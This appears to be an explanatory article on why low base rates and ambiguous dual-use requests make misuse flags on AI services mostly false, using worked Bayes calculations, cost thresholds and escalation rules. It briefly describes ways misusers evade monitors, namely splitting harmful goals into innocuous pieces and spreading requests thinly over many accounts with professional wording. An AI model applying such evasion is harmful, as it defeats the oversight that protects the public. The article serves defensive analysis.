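# Low base rates and indeterminate labels in automated misuse detection across large user populations

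## What population-wide misuse detection does and how its errors are counted

Automated misuse detection uses software to screen what people send to an online service, and what the service sends back, for the small share that involves serious abuse, such as help with cyberattacks, the planning of violence, and sexual images of children. AI companies and online platforms screen all their users because they don't know in advance which few are involved, and no staff could read all the traffic. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its detection systems have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models use to handle text.

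The main tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a category or score to an item such as a message or an image. If the result points to misuse, the system raises a flag, which marks the item as possible misuse before anyone has checked it. Flags are hard to interpret for two reasons. Serious misuse is so rare that most flagged users can be harmless even when the classifier's error rate is low. Some requests also have no settled label, because the same words could come from a security engineer or an intruder.

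### What companies screen, and when

Companies can screen a single message (the user's prompt or the model's reply), a whole conversation, or an account's activity over weeks or months. They need the larger units because a message can look innocent by itself. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI explains that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. Some users exploit this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the "decomposition attack", in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous pieces so that no single piece trips a filter. At the account level, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose, for example, an automated influence campaign that no one conversation would reveal.

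Screening can happen before, during or after the model's reply. Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that work during the exchange. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that check both the request and the model's output and can stop an answer. A second Anthropic system runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it appends a short instruction to the conversation. Claude then briefly assesses whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This second system flags conversations for investigation but blocks nothing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful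 activity*.

A filter that runs before the reply can prevent the harm, but it has very little time and can use only the text so far. A later check can use the whole conversation, but by then the damage may be done. Pramod and colleagues point out that stolen data, for example, cannot be recalled.

Flags also come from sources other than classifiers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists, user reports, and hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a database of known abuse material.

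### What can follow a flag

Some responses affect only the conversation. The company can allow the flagged request, refuse it, or steer the answer. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that change how Claude responds. The company can also use a fallback, where a less capable model answers the request. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service in July 2026, it notified users whose requests the filters had blocked and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI announced another option on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

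Other responses affect the person using the account. In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari describes how OpenAI handles attempts to obtain abusive material involving children. ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a longer restriction, closure of the account and a report to the police.

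At OpenAI, trained staff review activity flagged for suspected violence before the company takes heavier measures. They look at the activity together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case for further checking. A limited number of cases go on to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It reports child abuse material separately to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the center for January to June 2026.

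Users can appeal bans, but by then they have already lost access. A mistaken fallback gives the user a weaker answer, while a mistaken police report can send officers to their home. How many false flags are acceptable therefore depends first on which response a flag triggers.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse, and a classifier flags 90 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 conversations.

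| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all screened items that are misuse, here 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The *true-positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. *Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are real misuse, here 90 of 10,089, or 0.9%.

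The first two error rates are calculated along the rows of the table, while precision is calculated down the "Flagged" column. In this table, 99.1% of flags are false, about 111 for every true one, although the false-positive rate is 1%. It is easy to misread that rate as the share of flags that are false.

This system is also 99% accurate. Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the classifier gets right, which here is 90 plus 989,901 out of a million, or 99.0%. Nearly all of those are harmless conversations that it left alone. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate and find no misuse. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the accuracy figure how likely a flagged conversation is to be misuse.

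Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. This follows from Bayes' rule, which calculates precision from the base rate and the two error rates, and so limits what any flag can establish.

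The flag is still very useful for choosing which conversations to review. It raises the estimated chance that a conversation is misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. A team that read all 10,089 flagged conversations would find 90 of the 100 real cases and skip 99% of the traffic. But the flag would be a very poor sole basis for a ban, because about 111 of every 112 flagged conversations are not misuse.

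Most classifiers produce a score, and the company picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless users. Anthropic does this deliberately for cybersecurity requests. It calls the probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose the "safety margin", and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Pramod and colleagues instead limit the false-positive rate to 10% and look for the monitor that catches the most misuse within that limit. This is workable for comparing monitors on a test set, but in the million conversations above it would allow 99,990 false flags. They note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark, so they avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision with recall and changes with the base rate.

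The rates in the example are similar to those of a real system. On Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier's labels are not confirmed misuse, so the 78% is not quite a true-positive rate as defined above. Precision also depends on how common harmful conversations are. If they were as rare as in the example, there would be 78 true flags and 9,999 false ones, and precision would be just under 0.8%.

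A false-positive rate applies to a particular unit, such as a conversation or a user. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a harmless user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag. Real errors probably cluster, so a few people get many flags and most get none. The rate is also an average over very different kinds of harmless item. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector, which looks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) under an attacker's control, flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. A population with many security professionals would generate far more false flags than one of people asking for recipes.

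### When the text does not settle the label

The table works only if every conversation belongs in one of its two rows. Suppose someone pastes in the source code of a company's login page and asks a model to find its security weaknesses. This is useful, routine work if the person maintains the page, but the first step of an attack if they intend to break in. The request may be worded identically in both cases.

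Anthropic calls capabilities of this kind *dual use*, meaning that they can serve benign or harmful purposes, and gives scanning code for vulnerabilities as an example. According to its account of the Fable 5 filters, whether work is legitimate or harmful in the riskier cases depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. A classifier that processes only the text can't determine either, so Anthropic sorts requests by type of activity into four categories. It aims to block all prohibited use, which includes writing ransomware. It also expects to block high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust, even though this is everyday work for professional testers. It expects to allow many low-risk dual use requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. This category includes finding weaknesses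 that other models or tools can already find, and probably the login-page request. The fourth category is benign use, such as debugging, where blocks are likely to be false positives.

Anthropic was less selective when it launched Fable 5. It blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, expecting many false positives among legitimate users.

A conversation like the one about the login page is an indeterminate case, meaning that nobody can settle its correct label from the available evidence. The 9,999 false flags in the example were harmless conversations, and a better classifier would have flagged fewer of them. But no classifier can recover a fact that is missing from the text. Human reviewers have more context, which is why OpenAI uses them where automated systems may miss intent, but they may also be unable to check whether the user works for the company.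 Someone still has to count the case as misuse or harmless, or leave it out, and this choice of default label changes the measured error rates even when the classifier stays the same.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Calculations like the one in the example show what follows from given base and error rates, but not what those rates are. Experiments can measure error rates on items that researchers have labelled, but misuse is usually far more common among those items than on a real service. This difference can greatly affect precision. In the study of hijacked agents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

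Figures from deployed systems concern real users but often lack the total needed to calculate a rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations those referrals were drawn from. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* discloses more about mistakes, listing 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but this is not the share of bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed. The ban total also covers every kind of policy breach, including use from unsupported regions.

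Individual cases show the steps that led to a decision. In a letter about the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI described how an automated system flagged the perpetrator's account, human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it in June 2025 without referring it to police. Such cases can reveal a weak point in the procedure but not how often it fails, because the public mostly hears about a flag when something has gone badly wrong.

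## How rarity limits what a flag can tell

The arithmetic behind the 90 real flags and 9,999 false ones is simplest in odds, which compare how many items are misuse with how many are not. In the running example the odds of misuse are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

*odds after a flag = base-rate odds × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)*

The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a misuse conversation than a harmless one. Here it is 90% ÷ 1% = 90. A flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become 90 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 111. The precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

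A flag from the same classifier can therefore be much more trustworthy in one population than in another. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of teaching slides for psychologists, compares one diagnostic test in two clinics. The test detects 87.5% of people with a disorder and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

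### Why the false-positive rate is the binding limit

For half of all flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio in the running example would have to reach 9,999. Raising the true-positive rate alone can't achieve this, because the rate can't exceed 100%. A classifier that caught all 100 misuse conversations but still wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have a precision of 0.99%, up from 0.89%. If the false-positive rate instead fell 111-fold, from 1% to about 0.009%, the classifier would wrongly flag 90 of the 999,900 harmless conversations while still catching 90 misuse conversations, so half its flags would be correct.

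The table gives precision for a classifier that catches 90% of misuse.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Each time misuse becomes ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision the same. As a rule of thumb, most flags are false unless the false-positive rate is below the base rate.

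*The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, a blog post on finding malicious web addresses in company traffic, considers a classifier that detects 99% of them with a 10% false-positive rate. If one item in a million is malicious, as the post assumes, an alert has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. The post mistakenly concludes that a true-positive rate above 99.9999% would be needed, since even 100% would leave that chance almost unchanged. It later makes a better argument, using a simple rule that raises an alert when an outside machine contacts many internal addresses within a short time. By construction, this rule has no false positives for scanning, but it can't establish whether the person running the scan means harm.

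A very low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. If a classifier wrongly flags none of 1,000 harmless test items, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean a precision of 3% in the running example. Ruling out a rate above 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless items without a false flag. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety service. Wherever the service made no false flags, the plain calculation gives a precision of 100%, so *SITO* also reports a cautious lower bound on precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The bound uses the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false-positive rate.

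Those base rates are still high for serious misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict another model's unethical action before it happens, assumes 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are real. None of the models it tested met both thresholds. A monitor that just met them would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, under 0.3% of that monitor's flags would be real.

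### Axelsson's security officer

In an argument first presented at a conference in 1999, Axelsson worked out what this means for one person answering the alarms at a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The installation produces about 1,000,000 audit records a day, which log what users and programs do. He assumed two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to a break-in. If ten records count as one event, the detector has to judge 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins.

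Suppose a detector monitors about 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. If it catches both and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of break-ins at the same false alarm rate, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are real.

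Axelsson worried that a security officer who received a hundred alarms a day would soon learn to ignore them all, even though the workload might be feasible. He set the tolerable share of false alarms at 50% and thought even this too generous, citing research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Nobody had yet run such experiments on computer security staff. He concluded that designers should measure false alarms against the number of break-ins they expect to detect rather than the number of harmless events.

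He then compared his requirement with the few published tests of real detectors. Several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a given user or computer. Some others came close, including the best signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack. But detection rates in the signature tests fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson also suspected that the tests understated false alarm rates, because the harmless background traffic hardly varied between training and testing.

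The weak point of the argument is its inputs. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and he modelled a single type of intrusion with a fixed unit of ten records. He added that proving detectors could never be good enough would take as much work as proving that they were. He also expected harmless activity to grow faster than attacks, which matters a good deal for AI companies. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one harmless conversation a week, a 1% false-positive rate would produce 12 million false flags a week. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 12,000.

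### An older standard from psychology

Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier, when they used questionnaires to classify patients and decide on treatment. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, proposed calling a test efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could check most tests against this standard because, as Meehl and Rosen complained, the people publishing them virtually never reported base rates.

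The classifier in the running example fails Meehl and Rosen's standard because it is less accurate than a program that never flags anything. Compared with that program, a classifier makes one more correct decision for each real flag and one fewer for each false flag, so it meets the standard only if more than half its flags are real. The standard therefore leads to the same limit of 0.009%.

A test can be more accurate than simply assuming that nobody has a condition when the condition is common, but less accurate when it is rare. Vrieze gives figures for a scale from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. In a group where 45% of people had the condition of interest, the scale classified 82% of people correctly, while assuming that nobody had it would have been correct for 55%. In a group where only 16% had it, the scale classified 74% correctly, while the same assumption would have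 been correct for 84%.

Meehl and Rosen's standard counts a missed case and a false flag as equally bad, which is rarely true of misuse. A company may reasonably act on flags that are mostly false if the action is mild and the harm it prevents is severe. The standard does show that accuracy won't justify those flags, so the company needs to argue that acting on them prevents more harm than it causes.

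### Checking the flags again

Most systems pass flagged items to a stronger model or a human reviewer before acting on them, which works well in theory. The first classifier flags 10,089 conversations, of which 90 are misuse, so the base rate among these is 0.9% instead of 0.01%. If the second check also catches 90% of misuse and wrongly passes 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it passes 81 of the 90 misuse conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 45%, and the system still finds 81 of the original 100 misuse conversations.

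The assumption that the two checks make independent errors is weak. The falsely flagged conversations resembled misuse closely enough for the classifier to flag them, and whatever caused the error, perhaps talk of exploits or a violent passage in a novel, may also mislead the next checker. If the second check passes 20% of the false flags, 2,000 harmless conversations get through along with the 81 real cases, and precision is about 4%. Even if it kept all 90 real cases, precision would be only 4.3%.

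Both versions of the second check could have the same advertised error rate. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of all harmless conversations makes 9,999 false flags in the million. A company can't tell from that rate whether the first classifier also flagged 100 of those conversations or 2,000. It can find out only by testing the second check on the first one's mistakes. For at least half of the final flags to be real, the second check could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of those mistakes.

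Evidence from other fields suggests that overlap is normal. Clinical psychologists combine several imperfect tests for depression because they have no perfect one. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* notes that the results are generally correlated among people with the same true status. In slides, Vrieze multiplies the likelihood ratios of two independent tests, which raises the probability that the patient in the 25% clinic has the disorder from 74% to 98%. Vrieze warns, however, that independent, valid tests are rare, and that the correlation may differ between people with and without the disorder.

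Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven AI safety monitors and found that most pairs missed the same harmful requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. This finding concerns missed misuse, so it doesn't show how often the monitors wrongly flag the same harmless requests. But Karne traced the misses to a shared tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, which could plausibly also lead several monitors to flag the same harmless but bluntly worded request.

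A second check helps more when it uses information the first one lacked. For example, a reviewer might look at the rest of an account's activity or confirm that a customer is a security firm. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* also recommends a follow-on system that adds context to each alert until false positives approach zero, but it does not test one.

### Many flags on one account

Companies also look for accounts with several flags. If a classifier has a 1% false-positive rate, a harmless user with 100 conversations gets one false flag on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of that user getting five or more is about 0.34%, and the chance of eight or more is under 1 in 100,000.

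Now suppose a service has a million accounts with 100 conversations each, and 100 of the accounts belong to misusers who would all reach any of these thresholds. Selecting accounts with at least five flags would catch those 100 and about 3,400 harmless accounts, so under 3% of the selected accounts would be real cases. Requiring eight flags would catch the same 100 and only about eight harmless accounts, raising the share of real cases to over 90%. In this example, counting flags seems to solve the problem, and the idea has appealed to system designers. Apple's planned scanner for abuse images, for instance, would have acted only after a set number of matches.

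The calculation fails for a virologist. A conversation about how a virus infects cells may falsely trip a biology filter because of its vocabulary, and the virologist's next hundred conversations will use the same vocabulary. The flags then all reflect the same fact, that this person works on viruses, so they add little evidence about intent.

Suppose that 1 harmless user in 1,000 does work of this type, and that the classifier wrongly flags 20% of their conversations. The average false-positive rate across the service can stay at 1% if everyone else's is 0.98%, so the average would not reveal the problem. But nearly all of these 1,000 people would get eight or more flags, so the eight-flag rule would select them along with the 100 misusers, and precision would drop from over 90% to about 9%. Raising the threshold to fifteen flags would hardly help, because about 92% of the specialists would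 reach that too.

The 20% is invented, but false-positive rates do differ by subject. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports results for four versions of a harm classifier, each built on a different language model. None flagged any of the harmless coding and mathematics prompts in two standard test sets, but they wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of a set of general instructions. The average false-positive rate over seven sets was under 1.5%. Even if both asked only harmless questions, a person with varied questions would build up many more flags on such a system than a programmer would.

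Courts and hospitals face the same problem when deaths cluster around one nurse. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a report on investigating medical staff suspected of harming patients, points out that a nurse may work shifts on which more patients die. It recommends comparing like with like, and using statistical models that allow for more variation than chance alone would produce, because some causes will go unmeasured. The equivalent in misuse detection would be to compare a virologist's flags with those of other virologists.

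The report also warns about a circular effect. A pathologist who knows that a suspected killer was on duty may be more likely to call an unclear death suspicious, and that judgment then strengthens the case against the suspect. A reviewer who sees nine earlier flags on an account could treat an ambiguous tenth conversation in the same way. The report recommends keeping examiners unaware of such information until they have recorded their findings. Misuse reviewers can't follow this completely, because some misuse is visible only as a pattern over time, but they could record a judgment on the conversation before opening the account's history.

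### Estimating the base rate from the flags

All these calculations take the base rate as given, and no company knows it exactly. The flag rate is a bad substitute. In the running example 1.0089% of conversations are flagged and 0.01% are misuse, a hundredfold difference. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It starts from the fact that flags come from two sources:

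*flag rate = true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)*

Solving for the base rate gives:

*base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)*

With the running figures this is (1.0089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 0.01%, the true base rate. But the result depends on a difference of 0.0089 percentage points between two much larger numbers. If the company believes its false-positive rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.12%, twelve times too high. If the company believes the rate is 1.1%, the formula gives minus 0.10%, which is impossible. Sampling error is typically about 0.1 percentage points when a 1% rate is measured on 10,000 harmless items. A million items would reduce it to 0.01 points, which is still as large as the base rate.

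The same thing happens in medicine at much higher base rates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) applies the formula to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true rate near zero or several times the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which an earlier validation study had measured on only 32 uninfected people.

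The formula also needs error rates that hold for the population being screened. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of such rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using it. Misuse monitors have this problem because their false-positive rate depends on what people write about. A rate measured on coding prompts could be too low for a service where people ask about everything, and even a small difference would ruin an estimate of a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

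Researchers now apply the same correction to AI models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a set of items with known labels and widens the confidence interval to match. The wider interval shows the uncertainty but can't remove it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers, has to set its estimate to zero whenever the classifier marks fewer pairs than its 3.2% false-positive rate alone would produce. Similar pairs may still exist in those cases.

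The correction can also fail in the other direction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked the work of automated agents handling transactions. The judge reported no defects in one batch that contained some, and no formula can recover a base rate when a detector flags nothing. The paper also acknowledges a mismatch in its own illustration, which combines a recall measured per pattern of defect with a flag rate measured per turn of conversation. A company that combined rates per message with rates per account would make the same mistake.

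Reviewing a sample of flags is much more reliable because it avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers, provided that reviewers can tell which flags are real. If they check 1,000 of the 10,089 flags at random, they should find about nine real ones, give or take three. Multiplying the share of real flags by the flag rate and dividing by the true-positive rate gives a base rate of about 0.01%, uncertain by around a third. The method still requires an estimate of how much misuse the classifier misses.

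### Whether one base rate fits everyone

One objection to this arithmetic is that there is no single base rate. Misuse is more common in some groups of accounts than others, and a company often knows something about the account. Philosophers have debated a general version of this problem. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticised Koehler's survey of the subject for not separating cases where a person must use a base rate as their probability from cases where they may but need not. Part of the difficulty is choosing the *reference class*, the group from which the rate comes. A flagged user might belong to the class of all users, of new accounts, or of accounts that share a payment card with a banned one, and each class has a different rate.

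The objection is right about individual flags. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations have such a link to banned accounts, and these include 50 conversations with misuse, half of the total. The base rate among them is 0.5%, and the same classifier produces 45 real flags and about 100 false ones, a precision of 31%. Among the other 990,000 conversations, it produces 45 real flags and about 9,900 false ones, a precision of 0.45%. A reviewer who starts with the flagged conversations from linked accounts finds half of the real flags after reading 145 conversations.

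Separating out the conversations linked to a banned account does not reduce the classifier's 9,999 false flags, because that total depends on the false-positive rate and the volume of harmless traffic. Reducing it would require a higher threshold for unlinked conversations, and the classifier would then miss more of the misuse among them. A link to a banned account is also weak evidence by itself, since 9,950 of the 10,000 linked conversations are harmless. The narrower the class, the fewer confirmed cases there are from which to estimate its rate of misuse.

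Clustering helps most after a confirmed case. If one person is behind 20 misuse conversations, confirming one of them makes the other flags on that account far more credible. Before a case is confirmed, clustering helps less. Axelsson allowed for it by assuming ten records per break-in, and he still arrived at a false-alarm rate limit of 1 in 100,000. He also doubted that attacks would ever become common enough to solve the problem, since an installation with a rate of 30% or more would already be in serious trouble. Even if misuse in the running example became ten times more common, say during a coordinated campaign, precision would be only 8.3%.

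Misusers can also deliberately make flags less reliable. Elahi, Murdoch and Goldberg (2014), in *Censorship Resistance*, analyse this for people who evade a state censor by disguising forbidden traffic as an ordinary internet service. When the censor's false-positive rate is at least as large as the share of forbidden traffic, much of what it blocks is legitimate. The evaders gain from keeping their own traffic rare, because a larger share of the blocks then falls on innocent users. Misusers of an AI service could do much the same by spreading requests thinly over many accounts and wording them like routine professional work. Each account would then contain fewer harmful requests, and those requests would be harder to tell from harmless ones, so counting flags per account would work worst against the most careful misusers.

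## When to allow, refuse or escalate: the decision rule

Whether a company should act on a flag that has a 0.9% chance of being right depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A short calculation combines the two, and many arguments about misuse filters are really about the numbers that go into it.

### Allow or refuse

Let *p* be the probability that a request is misuse, given everything the company knows about it. Wrongly refusing a harmless user costs *R*, wrongly answering a misuser costs *H*, and correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the request has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

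*p > R ÷ (R + H)*

If a wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm (R = 1) and answering a misuser is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold for refusing is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. In the running example of a million conversations, a flagged conversation has a 0.9% chance of being misuse, so the company should refuse it even though it is almost certainly harmless. An unflagged conversation has a chance of about 0.001%, so the company should answer it. This policy causes 9,999 units of harm from wrongful refusals and 10,000 from the ten misuse conversations that the classifier missed, compared with 100,000 if the company answered everyone.

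Meehl and Rosen's standard, which requires more than half of all flags to be correct, is the special case where R and H are equal. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when they differ, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

The formula needs a probability that holds for the real service, and a classifier's score often doesn't. Suppose developers trained a classifier on a set in which half the examples were misuse, and it gives a request a score of 90%. That score means odds of misuse of 9 to 1 in the training set. On a service where 1 in 10,000 requests is misuse, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.09%. This is just under the threshold, so the company should answer the request. Elkan proves the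 general conversion, which assumes that only the base rate differs between training and use.

### Adding a check

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, let character-reading machines leave a doubtful character undecided. Engineers call this the *reject option*, a confusing name here because the machine leaves the item undecided rather than rejecting it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as the system leaves more items undecided. When both kinds of error are equally bad and leaving an item undecided is *c* times as bad as an error, the machine should leave it undecided whenever the probability of either class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

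For misuse the two errors have different costs. Let *E* be the cost of escalating a request, and assume for now that the check is instant and always right. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when E is less than *p* × H, and cheaper than refusing when E is less than (1 − *p*) × R. The company should therefore escalate when

*E ÷ H < p < 1 − E ÷ R*

With R = 1, H = 1,000 and E = 0.2, the band runs from 0.02% to 80%.

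| Probability of misuse | Without escalation | With escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02% | Allow | Allow |
| 0.02% to 0.1% | Allow | Escalate |
| 0.1% to 80% | Refuse | Escalate |
| Above 80% | Refuse | Refuse |

The flagged conversations, each with about a 0.9% chance of being misuse, now go to a checker. Checking all 10,089 carries a loss equivalent to about 2,018 wrongful refusals, compared with 9,999 for refusing them all. Escalating is the best choice for some range of probabilities only while a check carries less loss than about one wrongful refusal.

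Recent work on AI systems uses the lower edge of this band. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) has an AI agent ask a person before acting whenever its confidence is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the same condition to reviewing an answer that may be faulty. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile only when it costs less than 30% of the loss it would prevent.

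Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities when all errors are equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that if *c* is 0.2, the system only has to establish that a probability is above 80%, and whether it is 88% or 96% makes no difference. When misuse is rare and H is large, the estimates must be much more precise, because the company has to tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.03% chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and undecided cases if the estimates are wrong, and recommends a separate threshold for each class.

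Telling a language model the stakes of a decision can change its probability estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four AI code reviewers under a rule that made one kind of error ten times as costly as the other. It applied the same threshold to probabilities from a prompt that described the high cost and from a prompt with equal costs. The equal-cost probabilities led to lower losses for all four reviewers, so a company should get the probability first and apply the costs afterwards. Even with the equal-cost probabilities, at most 2.25% of the proposed code changes were approved at the high-cost threshold.

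### When H is very large

The threshold for refusing a user falls as H grows, where H is how many times worse it is to allow a misuser than to refuse a legitimate user. If H is 10,000 and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10,001, slightly below the base rate. A user about whom the company knows nothing is then already above the threshold, so the company should refuse everyone whom the classifier cannot positively clear.

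The classifier in the running example clears most people, because the absence of a flag lowers the chance of misuse to 0.001%. It can't clear the login-page request, because the wording isn't evidence either way and the probability of misuse stays at the base rate. The company refuses the request, although 9,999 of every 10,000 people who send it are harmless.

At H = 100,000 the threshold falls to 0.001%, slightly below the chance that an unflagged conversation is misuse. Without escalation, the company then minimizes its expected loss by refusing all million conversations. With escalation, it sends all of them for checking, because it can allow a request only when the probability of misuse is below 0.0002%. Only a classifier that misses less misuse would change these outcomes.

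### When reviewers are scarce

Even an inexpensive check may be unavailable if there are too few reviewers. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) gives 20 to 30 alerts an hour as the median workload of an analyst who reviews network alarms. At 25 an hour, reviewing the 10,089 flags would take about 400 hours. A 1% false-positive rate among ChatGPT's users could produce 12 million false flags a week, and reviewing them at the same speed would occupy 12,000 people working 40 hours a week. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the second quarter of 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024).

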